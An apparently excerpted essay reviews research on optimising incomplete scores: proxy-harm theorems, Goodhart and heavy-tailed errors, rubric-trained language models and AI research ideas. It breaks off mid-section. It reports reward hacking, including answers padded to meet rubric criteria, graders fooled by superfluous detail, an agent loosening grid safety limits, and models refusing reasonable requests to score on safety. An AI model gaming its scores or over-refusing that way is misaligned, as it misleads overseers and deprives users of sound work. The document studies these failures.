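Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, looked for conditions under which an incomplete score is certain to do harm. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. A robot's score depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so once the robot has used them all, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot moves the world step by step towards the highest score, and they assume almost nothing else about how it does so.

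Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer scores only revenue and engagement.

The site's highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each attribute. If the score is revenue plus engagement, the robot ends up with about 7.1 on each and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. A site that starts at 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4 has a total of 18.8, so its value can rise at first and then fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the site ended up worse than it began whichever two attributes the designer scored.

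Their first theorem covers any continuous score that rises with each attribute in it. If the robot's changes settle to a final state, every attribute outside the score ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still raise the score by lowering one of those attributes slightly and giving the freed resources to an attribute in the score, so it wouldn't have finished. This needn't be a disaster, because an attribute's lowest level might be acceptable.

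The second theorem concerns disaster, and it needs two conditions:

1. For any level of value, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or bad.
2. At least one attribute outside the score can fall far enough.

If both hold, optimising the score eventually takes the world's value below any given level, however terrible. Compactness is also provably necessary for a guarantee that covers every incomplete score. It is satisfied, for example, when the attributes' benefits and costs add up and each attribute brings less value per unit of resources as it grows.

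### Floors and starting points

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, shows with a small example how much depends on the second condition. The world has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and its value is x + y. The limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each, totalling 6.64. Optimising a score that counts only happiness produces 4.25 of it and no beauty.

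That is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't tell from compactness alone whether the score does harm. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would end up near −5.7, and if it could fall to −100, near −95.7. In the flood plan, spending on ditches can't go below zero, so the value never falls below 3.16 as long as the planner spends all the money on something useful.

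Neth thinks compactness is too weak for this reason, but also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value that limits how bad things can get. An incomplete score can do harm even when there is such a limit. Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every best possible state has at least one feature outside the score above its minimum. Maximising the score then misses the best state, but may still improve on the present.

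Actual Balance is a stricter condition. Some feature outside the score must be above its minimum today, and every state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than today. When the condition holds, optimising the score eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The flood plan with £5 million for each item meets it, because without ditches the plan's value can't exceed 3.16. A wasteful plan that spent only £1 million on each item would have a value of 2 and wouldn't meet it, so dropping the ditches could still be an improvement.

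I think Actual Balance is the more useful condition for judging a planner, because a health authority or a council wants to know whether its new plans will be worse than its old ones. Whether the condition holds depends on facts about the town or the valley. Neth also points out that all these results concern the long run, and that we can't tell from the model how soon the harm begins.

A score that covers every attribute can still cause this problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that rise with everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates, as x + 0.9y does. In its example, a restaurant's AI manager optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but might still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

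Cross and colleagues prove that when the possibilities are bounded, optimising such a score leads at worst to the worst of the efficient states, those in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. With the flood money, that again means a value of 3.16. They stress that they have shown only that such bad scores exist, and that they can't say how likely training is to produce one.

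### Two ways out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the harm. In one, the robot's instructions cover the full state of the world and require it to keep unscored attributes unchanged, so every gain in the score is a real gain. If the old flood plan spent £3 million each on ditches and pumps and wasted the rest, the planner would keep ditch spending at £3 million and raise pump spending to £7 million. The value would rise from 3.46 to 4.38, close to the best possible 4.47.

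But somebody has to know what to hold constant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard when the list of things to hold constant is long and partly unknown. A reviewer would also find it hard to confirm that the planner had left all of them unchanged.

The other remedy is to keep changing the score. With £8 million going to pumps and £2 million to ditches, an extra pound does twice as much good in the ditches, so the reviewer could reward spending on ditches until the split is even. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small updates like this improve the outcome if three assumptions hold. The score must cover whatever currently brings the most value per unit of resources, the robot must not waste anything, and the robot must move slowly compared with the updates. If the robot might be wasteful, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy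 a huge amount of something outside the score for a tiny gain.

The two methods can also be combined. At each step, the score covers the attributes that bring the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the robot holds everything else constant. The robot eventually reaches the best possible state.

Neth objects that anyone who could choose the right attributes at every step would need to be able to measure all of them, and so would hardly need an incomplete score. A more modest policy is to stop when things start getting worse and then look for a better score. People would only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be difficult when harm appears slowly. It may also be hard to tell after a flood whether the plan or the weather was to blame.

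### Why weak incentives can be best

Economists met a similar problem when they asked why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing, which the tests didn't measure, and thought a fixed salary would be better.

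Their model of a building contractor shows how the opponents could be right. The homeowner wants the work finished on time, which is easy to measure, but also wants care and good advice, which are harder to measure. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how that work is divided among these aims.

Suppose that amount is 10 hours and the value of the job follows the same formula as the flood plan. If the builder splits the hours evenly between speed and care, the job is worth 4.47. If the owner offers a bonus for speed, the builder might work 12 hours but will spend all of them on speed, since an hour of care earns nothing, and the value falls to 3.46. The builder would have to work 20 hours to match the value the owner got under the fixed wage.

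Holmstrom and Milgrom make the stronger assumption that the job is worthless if the builder takes no care at all. They then prove that, among contracts that pay a wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best one sets the bonus to zero. This is true even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk, although aversion to that risk had been the standard explanation for weak incentives.

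The answer changes if the two tasks don't compete so directly. When the measured task can be measured perfectly and the other can't be measured at all, their formula for the best bonus comes to

bonus = value of one more unit of measured work − value of the unmeasured work lost because of it

If a unit of speed and a unit of care are each worth 1 to the owner, and each extra unit of speed reduces care by 0.6 units, the best bonus is 0.4 per unit of speed. If the tasks help each other, so that each extra unit of speed adds 0.6 units of care, the best bonus is 1.6. If each extra unit of speed reduces care by more than one unit, the owner should penalise speed.

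Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains some real contracts, although other explanations may fit too. Fast-food franchisees usually keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. The franchisee owns the business and will suffer if it decays, but a manager with a strong sales bonus might neglect it.

A language model doesn't need a wage to work. The closest equivalent of the builder's unpaid care is what the model already does before approval training. Like a weak bonus, approval training can be kept weak by heavily penalising drift from the original model or by stopping early. Weak training can protect the ditches only if the original model's plans would have given them some money.

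In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when a score can contain very little information about what people want, there is some score that, combined with a suitable penalty for drift, will produce better results than the starting point. This holds provided that some of the equally promising starting policies are in fact better than others. They don't give a way to find the right amount of optimisation pressure in advance.

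In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues also prove that when an extremely capable system pursues a fixed objective without limits, ruling out disaster can take an impossibly large amount of information about people's preferences. One of their examples is a programming agent that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. Safety shutdowns cause most outages, so the agent loosens the safety limits. The main proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, and they relax this assumption only in a special case.

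They also note that most known examples of AI systems exploiting their scores have been harmless, and that developers can usually fix a fault once they know about it. Their proof concerns objectives that reward outcomes, which they contrast with objectives that judge actions directly. A reviewer who scores a flood plan before anyone builds it is closer to judging an action, so the result doesn't obviously apply.

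Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, since tools can interact just as the measures in a plan can. A system with 100 tools has 4,950 pairs of tools. If every pair matters and the evaluation has 100 criteria, it covers about 2 percent of what it should. If only one pair in a hundred matters, the same criteria cover about two-thirds. Their proof that coverage eventually falls to zero holds in both cases, so it helps little in judging a system with a realistic number of tools.

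### Goodhart's law and very large errors

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. Most people know the idea in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Several researchers have tried to work out when this is true. They usually model the score as the true value plus an error and ask what happens to the true value as the score gets very high.

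Whether optimising a score helps or does harm depends heavily on how often the score contains very large errors. If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare, so a very high score probably reflects both a good plan and some error in its favour. Very large errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, and the highest scores may come almost entirely from them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of outcomes, from optimisation remaining useful, to becoming useless, to doing harm.

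El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate how selective people can be before a score stops being a useful guide. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.99 with the true value, which is better than any reviewer is likely to manage. If the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, choosing from less than about the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. If the errors are normal, the score remains a reasonable guide down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. At a correlation of 0.9, the limits are about the top half for power-law errors and about the top eighth for normal errors.

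Heavy-tailed errors also make the drift penalty less effective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that they can let a model reach an enormous average score with almost no drift and no improvement in true value. Suppose one plan in a million has an error above 1,000 points. If the model learns to write such plans one time in a hundred, its average score rises by at least 10, and the drift is only about 0.08. If one plan in ten billion has an error above 100,000 points, the model could get the same gain by writing such plans one time in 10,000, with a drift of about 0.001 and no improvement in the other 9,999 plans.

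Kwa and colleagues find the opposite when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value. As developers relax the drift penalty, the true value rises without limit, provided it has no upper bound. They tested two fairly small public reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If 1 percent of a model's outputs were the highest-scoring text they found, the drift would be about 13 and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed problem by capping the score.

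These results are less reassuring about the ditches, because the reviewer's error here depends on how the planner spends the money. The score falls short of the true value by (1 − λ)√y, so each pound taken from the ditches raises the score relative to the plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues say that errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of true value either.

In one bad case described by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the score's errors are heavy-tailed and the largest tend to occur where the true value is lowest, so choosing higher and higher scores drives the true value towards zero. The true value falls faster if the tail is somewhat lighter. A ten-point rubric would prevent errors of that size, but a plan could still earn all ten points without budgeting any money for the ditches.

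## What happens when plans and answers are trained on written criteria

Two groups of researchers have trained language models on rubrics and then had other judges assess the results, one group using research plans and the other using answers to medical and science questions. Companies use similar methods for their main products. According to Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report using rubrics for tasks that are hard to check automatically, although companies only partly describe this kind of training.

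### Learning to plan from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write a research plan for a goal that a scientist provides. Carrying out every proposed study would have been far too slow and expensive, so they graded the plans with rubrics drawn from other scientists' published papers.

One model read each paper and wrote down the paper's problem as a goal, along with a reference solution and 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model selected the best 10 criteria and kept one goal per paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, with further sets from medicine and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

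One goal was to find a way to keep the documentation of software tools accurate and useful for language models. Some of its criteria repeated the goal, for example that the system must be fully automated. Others were new, for example that the system should learn about the tools by trial and error.

The planner was Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and it saw only the goal. The grader was a frozen copy of the same model, which also saw the criteria and the reference solution. A model can grade its own plans because checking a plan against a list of criteria is easier than working out what the list should contain. The grader counted a criterion as met only if it found none of seven kinds of fault in the relevant part of the plan, including vagueness, overlooked weaknesses and unnecessary cost.

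Goel and colleagues trained the planner without a penalty for drifting from the original model, because a smaller planner had done better without one. According to a stronger grader, the smaller planner met 29.7 percent of the criteria without the penalty and 23.3 percent with it. Only stopping training early therefore kept the planner close to its original behavior.

In early runs the plans grew much longer. The planner couldn't see the criteria, so each extra paragraph was another chance to meet one, and model graders also tend to favour long answers. Goel and colleagues therefore set a limit of 750 words:

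reward = criteria met / all criteria − 1 if the plan is too long

A 900-word plan that met all ten criteria would score 0, the same as a 700-word plan that met none. The planner's reasoning before writing had no length limit. Plans needed one because scoring them on their content with a rubric had made them longer, which nobody wanted.

### What the experts preferred

For the main test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time. In the 33 cases where all three agreed, they chose it 31 times. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

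| Which plan is better on this point? | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better research results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The soundness result counts against a simple version of the argument, in which approval training produces plans that only look good. To judge soundness, the experts asked whether a plan checked for confounding factors and rival explanations, which a superficial plan would probably leave out. They also noted that the trained model's plans often tested implicit aspects of the goal more rigorously, while the original plans were simpler but often were vague or broke a stated constraint.

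The rubrics seem to have contributed to this. The experts rated 84 percent of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so a planner that learned to meet them was mostly learning something useful.

For feasibility, the experts chose the plan with fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity, though they could accept a complicated step if the plan justified it. The trained model's plans therefore contained more padding, but they may still have been possible to carry out. The overall figure of 70 percent has a margin of about five points. If the margins for the other questions are similar, the clarity result is only just below an even split, but the feasibility result is well below it.

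Nobody carried out any of the plans. The 73.4 percent figure for research results comes from predictions by people who had read two descriptions, and they may share some of the grader's preference for plans that look thorough.

The plans for the tool documentation show both changes. The original model proposed to record how language models used each tool and to revise the documentation every few hours. The trained model also proposed to have a small language model try the tools, which could reveal problems nobody had run into yet. It then added a graph of relationships between tools, a dedicated software agent for every tool, and a rule to accept a revision only if confidence exceeded 0.85, but gave no reason for that number.

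GPT-5, one of the models that graded these two plans, found that the original plan fully met two criteria and the trained model's plan fully met five. One criterion required a system that could cover many tools without using much more computing power. GPT-5 gave both plans the same very low mark on this criterion, so the extra components in the trained model's plan did not lower its mark.

### A grader that misjudged cost

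Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade plans from different stages of training. The overall scores from the planner's own grader kept rising, but after about 120 training steps Claude's scores stopped keeping up. On cost and effort, the planner's own grader scored the plans higher as training went on, while Claude scored them lower.

Plans from late in training also contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have fooled the weaker grader. They kept the version of the planner from step 100, so the experts never saw those later plans. The experts' low opinion of feasibility therefore applies to a version from before the planner's overall scores diverged.

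Unnecessary cost was one of the seven faults the grader was supposed to look for, but the grader was bad at judging it. The flood plan had a different problem, because its rubric left out the ditches.

Stronger graders also had trouble with cost. When Goel and colleagues compared three of them, agreement on whether a plan covered a criterion ranged from 0.57 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on cost and effort ranged from 0.17 to 0.25. This measure can be low simply because most plans pass, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap still fairly directly supports the premise that some features of a plan are easier to check than others.

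Claude isn't an ideal judge, since its overall preferences matched the majority of experts only half the time. But the experts' own votes on feasibility support its assessment, and the three stronger graders, on average, rated the trained planner worse than the original on cost. Together, I think this evidence makes a reasonably good case that training added needless complexity.

It is harder to say which part of the training caused this. In a side experiment, Goel and colleagues trained one version of a smaller planner on both the goal's own criteria and the seven general faults, and another on the general faults alone. Model judges preferred the first version's plans 63 percent of the time overall, but only 16 percent on feasibility. Perhaps a list of specific criteria encourages a planner to add a step to the plan for each one. However, the first version also trained for twice as many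 training steps, which could have had the same effect.

The main experiment also had no copy trained on shuffled scores, like the one proposed earlier for the flood planner, so further training of any kind could explain part of the change.

### Inclusion criteria and fault criteria

A rubric can be incomplete even if every criterion in it is sensible. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. The model wrote answers rather than plans, but the score has the same form.

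Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 12,956 criteria for 500 questions by what the grader had to check. Most were what we call inclusion criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. The others were mainly fault criteria, which take away credit for errors, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. Inclusion criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and fault criteria 8.6 percent.

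This imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer needs, but can't list every way an answer might mislead. For the flood plan, it takes a minute to write "gives the capacity of each pipe". A general criterion against harmful interactions is also quick to write, but the grader still has to find the paved field and the cheaper pipe.

Training had very different effects on the two kinds of criteria:

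| | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Fault criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

If a perfect answer scores 100, the gain on inclusion criteria raised the average score by about 13.4 points, and the loss on fault criteria lowered it by about 0.2. Even if the model had failed every fault criterion, it would have lost only about 4.4 points compared with the original. Meeting another five percent of the inclusion criteria by weight would have offset that loss.

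The largest gain was on safety disclaimers. When the rubric called for one, the original model included it 26 percent of the time and the trained model 60 percent. A disclaimer helps some patients, but it is also about the easiest thing for a model to add to an answer.

### Judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked three leading models to compare the trained medical model's answers with the original's, first with the rubric and then without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On 304 of the 432 questions where neither vote was a tie, the judges' vote switched from the trained model to the original when the rubric was removed.

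The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The reversal is striking because the same three models took part in both comparisons. But the judges without the rubric weren't neutral, because their instructions asked them to rate conciseness, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. The trained model's answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, so they were bound to do worse under these instructions.

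The drop in factual correctness may reflect answers that make more claims, rather than a model that has become more careless with facts. The judges were told to give 5 for one or two errors and 1 for five or more, whatever the length of the answer. An answer that makes twice as many claims with the same proportion of errors would therefore get a lower mark. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed. A patient may still be worse off with five false statements among fifty than with two among twenty.

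Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence about the cause is correlational. They show that the rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion, that the model came to include more, and that its answers got longer and worse by the other judges' standards. They suggest training a second model on rubrics that give more weight to faults, but they haven't done this. They also trained only once in each setting, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results.

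They also tested the same trained model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, where fault criteria carry 22.5 percent of the weight. Overall quality fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. This doesn't show that training on a better-balanced rubric would do less harm, because the model had still learned from the original rubrics. Answer length also increased less on HealthBench, which may explain much of the difference.

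### Better graders help, but only partly

The medical model in this comparison had learned from a fairly good grader, which agreed with the three leading models on about 92 percent of individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and looked at the criteria that grader had recently started to credit. In medicine, the three leading models all rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in training and 65 percent by the end. With the better grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

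Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part requirement, or when it covered the right topic without making the required claim. Sometimes they accepted a recommendation without the explanation the criterion also required. A planner for the three clinics could learn from such a grader to propose the reserve building without giving the reason for it, the mildest of the losses described earlier.

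A leading judge working without the rubric still found that answers got worse under both graders, but the better grader cut the decline in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. Bad grading therefore caused much of the harm, but some remained when the grading was good. The remaining harm is the better evidence for the argument, because we would expect it if the criteria left out something important.

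Goel and colleagues' results show a similar reversal for plans, though only for one judge. When Claude graded medical research plans with the rubrics, the share of criteria met rose from 38.8 to 43.5 percent after training. But when it compared the trained and original planners' medical plans directly, it preferred the trained planner's only 28.5 percent of the time. Its results on the preprints were much the same. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained planner's plans in both fields. GPT-5 also agreed with the experts' majority view on machine-learning plans about three-quarters of the time, so its judgments probably deserve more weight than Claude's. It preferred the trained planner's plans 61 percent of the time in medicine and 56 percent of the time on the preprints, a modest lead.

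### Adding and giving up

The medical model's answers got worse mainly because it added material. It had room for about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so it could add another symptom without removing a useful warning. That makes the medical case a poor comparison for the clinics, where the full merger means giving up the reserve building.

In their survey, Shan and Shao draw a related distinction between three patterns. Some models pad their answers to look complete, some repeat the words of a criterion without meeting it, and others satisfy one criterion at the expense of another, as when a model refuses reasonable requests to score well on safety. Shan and Shao consider it established that models can over-optimise a proxy, but they describe their account of how models exploit the wording of rubrics as a synthesis of other people's work. The third pattern is closest to the argument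 about planners, and it is the one for which the medical experiment provides the least evidence.

Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words, so a plan that gains a paragraph about software agents may have to lose something else. They didn't record what the later plans dropped from the original ones. Someone could check by comparing the two sets, because the researchers have released the goals and rubrics, and the original model is public.

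### Criteria that repeat the question

A planner can also earn points by repeating what the user asked for. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, measured how often rubrics make this possible. They showed a model each question with its criteria and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. The model identified 31.3 percent of the criteria for Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals and 34.1 percent for their preprints.

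Wang and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 percent in their own collection of 20,000 questions. They wrote each question from a paper's aims and background, and based the criteria on a reference answer written from the paper's methods and experiments. A planner that only rephrased the question would therefore score very low.

This doesn't show that Goel and colleagues' planner earned its points by paraphrasing. Their grader had instructions not to accept a bare claim that the plan met a criterion, and the experts also found that the plans met more requirements. A criterion that repeats the question isn't always flawed, because someone who asks for a fully automated system does want one. Criteria that nobody could infer from the question may reward a planner for guessing the method in one particular paper when another method would have worked just as well.

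*PaperGym* also reports some evidence against the finding on feasibility. A model judge chose the best of three plans for each of Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals. One plan came from a small planner trained on the new collection, one from the same planner trained on an older set of science rubrics, and one from the untrained original. On "execution quality", which covers clarity, feasibility and practical structure, the judge chose the first planner's plan 54.6 percent of the time, the second's 31.1 percent and the original's 14.3 percent. Both trained versions therefore beat the original on roughly the qualities where Goel and colleagues' planner had lost.

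I would still give more weight to the experts, since a single model did all the judging in this test. The planner also had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that small may write such vague plans that almost any extra detail makes them easier to follow. The test combines clarity and feasibility in one question, so a large gain in clarity could hide a loss in feasibility. But the result suggests that rubric training doesn't always make plans less practical, and that the effect may depend on how good the planner was to begin with.

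### Knowledge that never reaches the rubric

All these experiments used criteria written by a person or a model. For research plans, the criteria came from published papers, which usually leave out much of what the researchers learned by doing the work. A paper may report the temperature of a sample without mentioning that the instrument gives odd readings when the door is open. A rubric taken from that paper can't reward a planner for accounting for those odd readings.

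So the implicit requirements that the trained planner handled well were missing from the goal but present in the paper. In the terms used earlier, they were unstated, not tacit. Training can bring such things back into a plan, which is encouraging because the flooded playing field is also unstated. But including the playing field lowered the score, whereas these requirements raised it.

Effects that arise from interactions are only slightly better covered. Goel and colleagues' grader went through a plan one criterion at a time, but it also checked whether each part was consistent with the rest, which can catch contradictions. GPT-5, for example, flagged that the original documentation plan was presented as needing no human annotation but relied on a program trained on human-annotated edits. But two parts of a plan can be consistent and still do harm together, as the paved field and the cheaper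 pipe did.

The padding may be the closest thing to a systemic effect in these experiments. A reviewer could defend the graph, the software agents and the threshold for accepting revisions individually, since each helps with some criterion, but together they bloat the plan. A student who has to build all of them will notice this sooner than a grader checking ten separate items. To test for other interactions, researchers would need goals where they already know which interaction matters, so that they could count how often the planner allows for it before and after training.

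## Whether plans that win approval work better

The experts who preferred the trained planner's research plans had only read them. Testing whether approved plans work better requires carrying out the plans, including those reviewers liked less. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports such a test of 43 ideas for research on language models.

### Forty-three ideas, before and after

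The ideas came from an earlier study of new ways to prompt language models. Experts had written some of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the rest. Reviewers who didn't know which were which had given the AI ideas higher scores, especially for novelty.

For the new study, 43 researchers chose the topics they wanted to work on, and each received a random idea from those topics. An AI idea went to 24 of them and an expert's idea to 19. They spent 103 hours on average testing the idea and writing a short paper about it. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers judged the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of 10:

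| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas at first scored significantly higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures, but they finished lower on all four. Their scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than those of the experts' ideas, which was also a statistically significant difference.

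It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse. If each of the 43 ideas counts once, none of the score differences after the ideas were carried out is significant. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the experts' ideas score significantly higher on everything in the table except novelty, but four or five reviews of one project aren't independent evidence about ideas in general. Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the two groups' scores would differ at this stage, and they accept that their study was too small to confirm it directly. They did show that the early scores were more inflated for the AI ideas than for the experts' ideas.

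The early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. In most cases, an idea's scores before and after were only weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so ideas that reviewers had found more exciting at first tended to get lower excitement scores later, although 24 ideas are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

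People reviewing a written idea often assumed it would work. One reviewer thought an AI idea for reducing social bias would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but added that the method might be useless. Nearly everyone who reviewed a finished project discussed how well the method had performed, and their scores often depended on it. One gave a low score to a method called Empathetic Cascading Networks because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

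Reviewers of the finished projects also complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods, heavy use of computing power and results that might not apply elsewhere. Reviewers of the written ideas had almost entirely overlooked these problems. A careful reader could probably have spotted a missing comparison in a proposal before anyone ran an experiment.

Another change concerned steps that are easy to propose but expensive to carry out. An AI idea about cultural differences proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers. One early reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who received the idea couldn't afford it and had a language model rate the answers instead. A later reviewer criticised the project for having no human ratings. The same thing happened to six of the 24 AI ideas and to none of the experts' ideas, even though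 the instructions had asked both for ideas that someone could carry out in three months.

This looks like the feasibility problem that Goel's experts found in trained research plans, but it explains only a small part of the fall in scores. When Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the scores of the experts' ideas.

### Was approval the cause?

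Claude 3.5 Sonnet's developer had trained it on people's preferences in general, not on these reviewers' scores. The study didn't test a version from before that training, so we can't tell whether the training made the model's ideas better or worse.

The AI ideas were, however, selected for how good they looked in writing. According to the earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), the agent wrote about 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, and a model ranked the distinct ones by comparing them in pairs. Each expert submitted one idea. Choosing the best-looking of many candidates tends to pick overrated ones, so this selection could have caused some of the fall without any training.

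The experts may also have known things they didn't write down. Someone who has spent years on prompting methods has seen many of them fail, and may avoid a certain kind of idea without being able to say why. The experts' proposals would then look modest but hold up well. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that a model from 2024 wrote fluently but wasn't a very good researcher.

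Differences between the people who did the work probably matter less. Those with AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 versus 113) but were slightly more familiar with their topics. Reviewers scored the two groups almost identically on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the original idea. Because assignment was random, it is also unlikely that one group had better researchers, though some imbalance is possible with 43 people.

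All the ideas in this experiment were about prompting, where a project takes a few weeks and the result is a test score. Plans for clinics and flood defences take longer and leave more room for side effects. The gap between how good a plan seems to a reader and how well it works could be larger there, but the experiment didn't test any such plans.

### Newer models

More recent evidence is mixed on whether better models have closed the gap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six current models a collection of papers published through 2025 and compared their proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts judged that the AI proposals came closest to the published papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst.

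So experts aren't always misled by the text of a proposal. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, though, because the experiments in the 2026 papers had already been done, and projects that fail rarely become papers. The experts were also predicting success, and nobody carried out the AI proposals to test those predictions.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for patterns that reviewers can't see in a single proposal. They identified the earlier studies that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, then asked nine models to propose a new idea from each set of studies. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas set out to connect separate strands of research, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. Combining existing methods was the main approach in 23 to 39 percent of the models' ideas and 5 percent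 of the human ones.

Each of these ideas may be sensible on its own, but a funding body that approved each on its merits could still end up with a hundred projects that combine methods and hardly any that test whether those methods work. The size of the difference is uncertain because the prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which may have encouraged them to make connections. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether training on approval was the cause.

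A small study by Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the final text rated the untested version higher in 10 of 26 pairs. Letting the judge look up related papers didn't prevent this. The untested versions might have worked better, but researchers had arrived at the tested ideas by running experiments and changing whatever failed, and the judge couldn't see that in the text.

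### When results come back

Planners do much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 20 models and 24 human experts directed experiments on eight problems in AI development. Each model or expert described an experiment, received the results from a separate AI programmer that ran it, and then designed the next one, up to a limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. A hidden test determined the final score, so a persuasive description alone could not raise it.

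Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best expert's result:

multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

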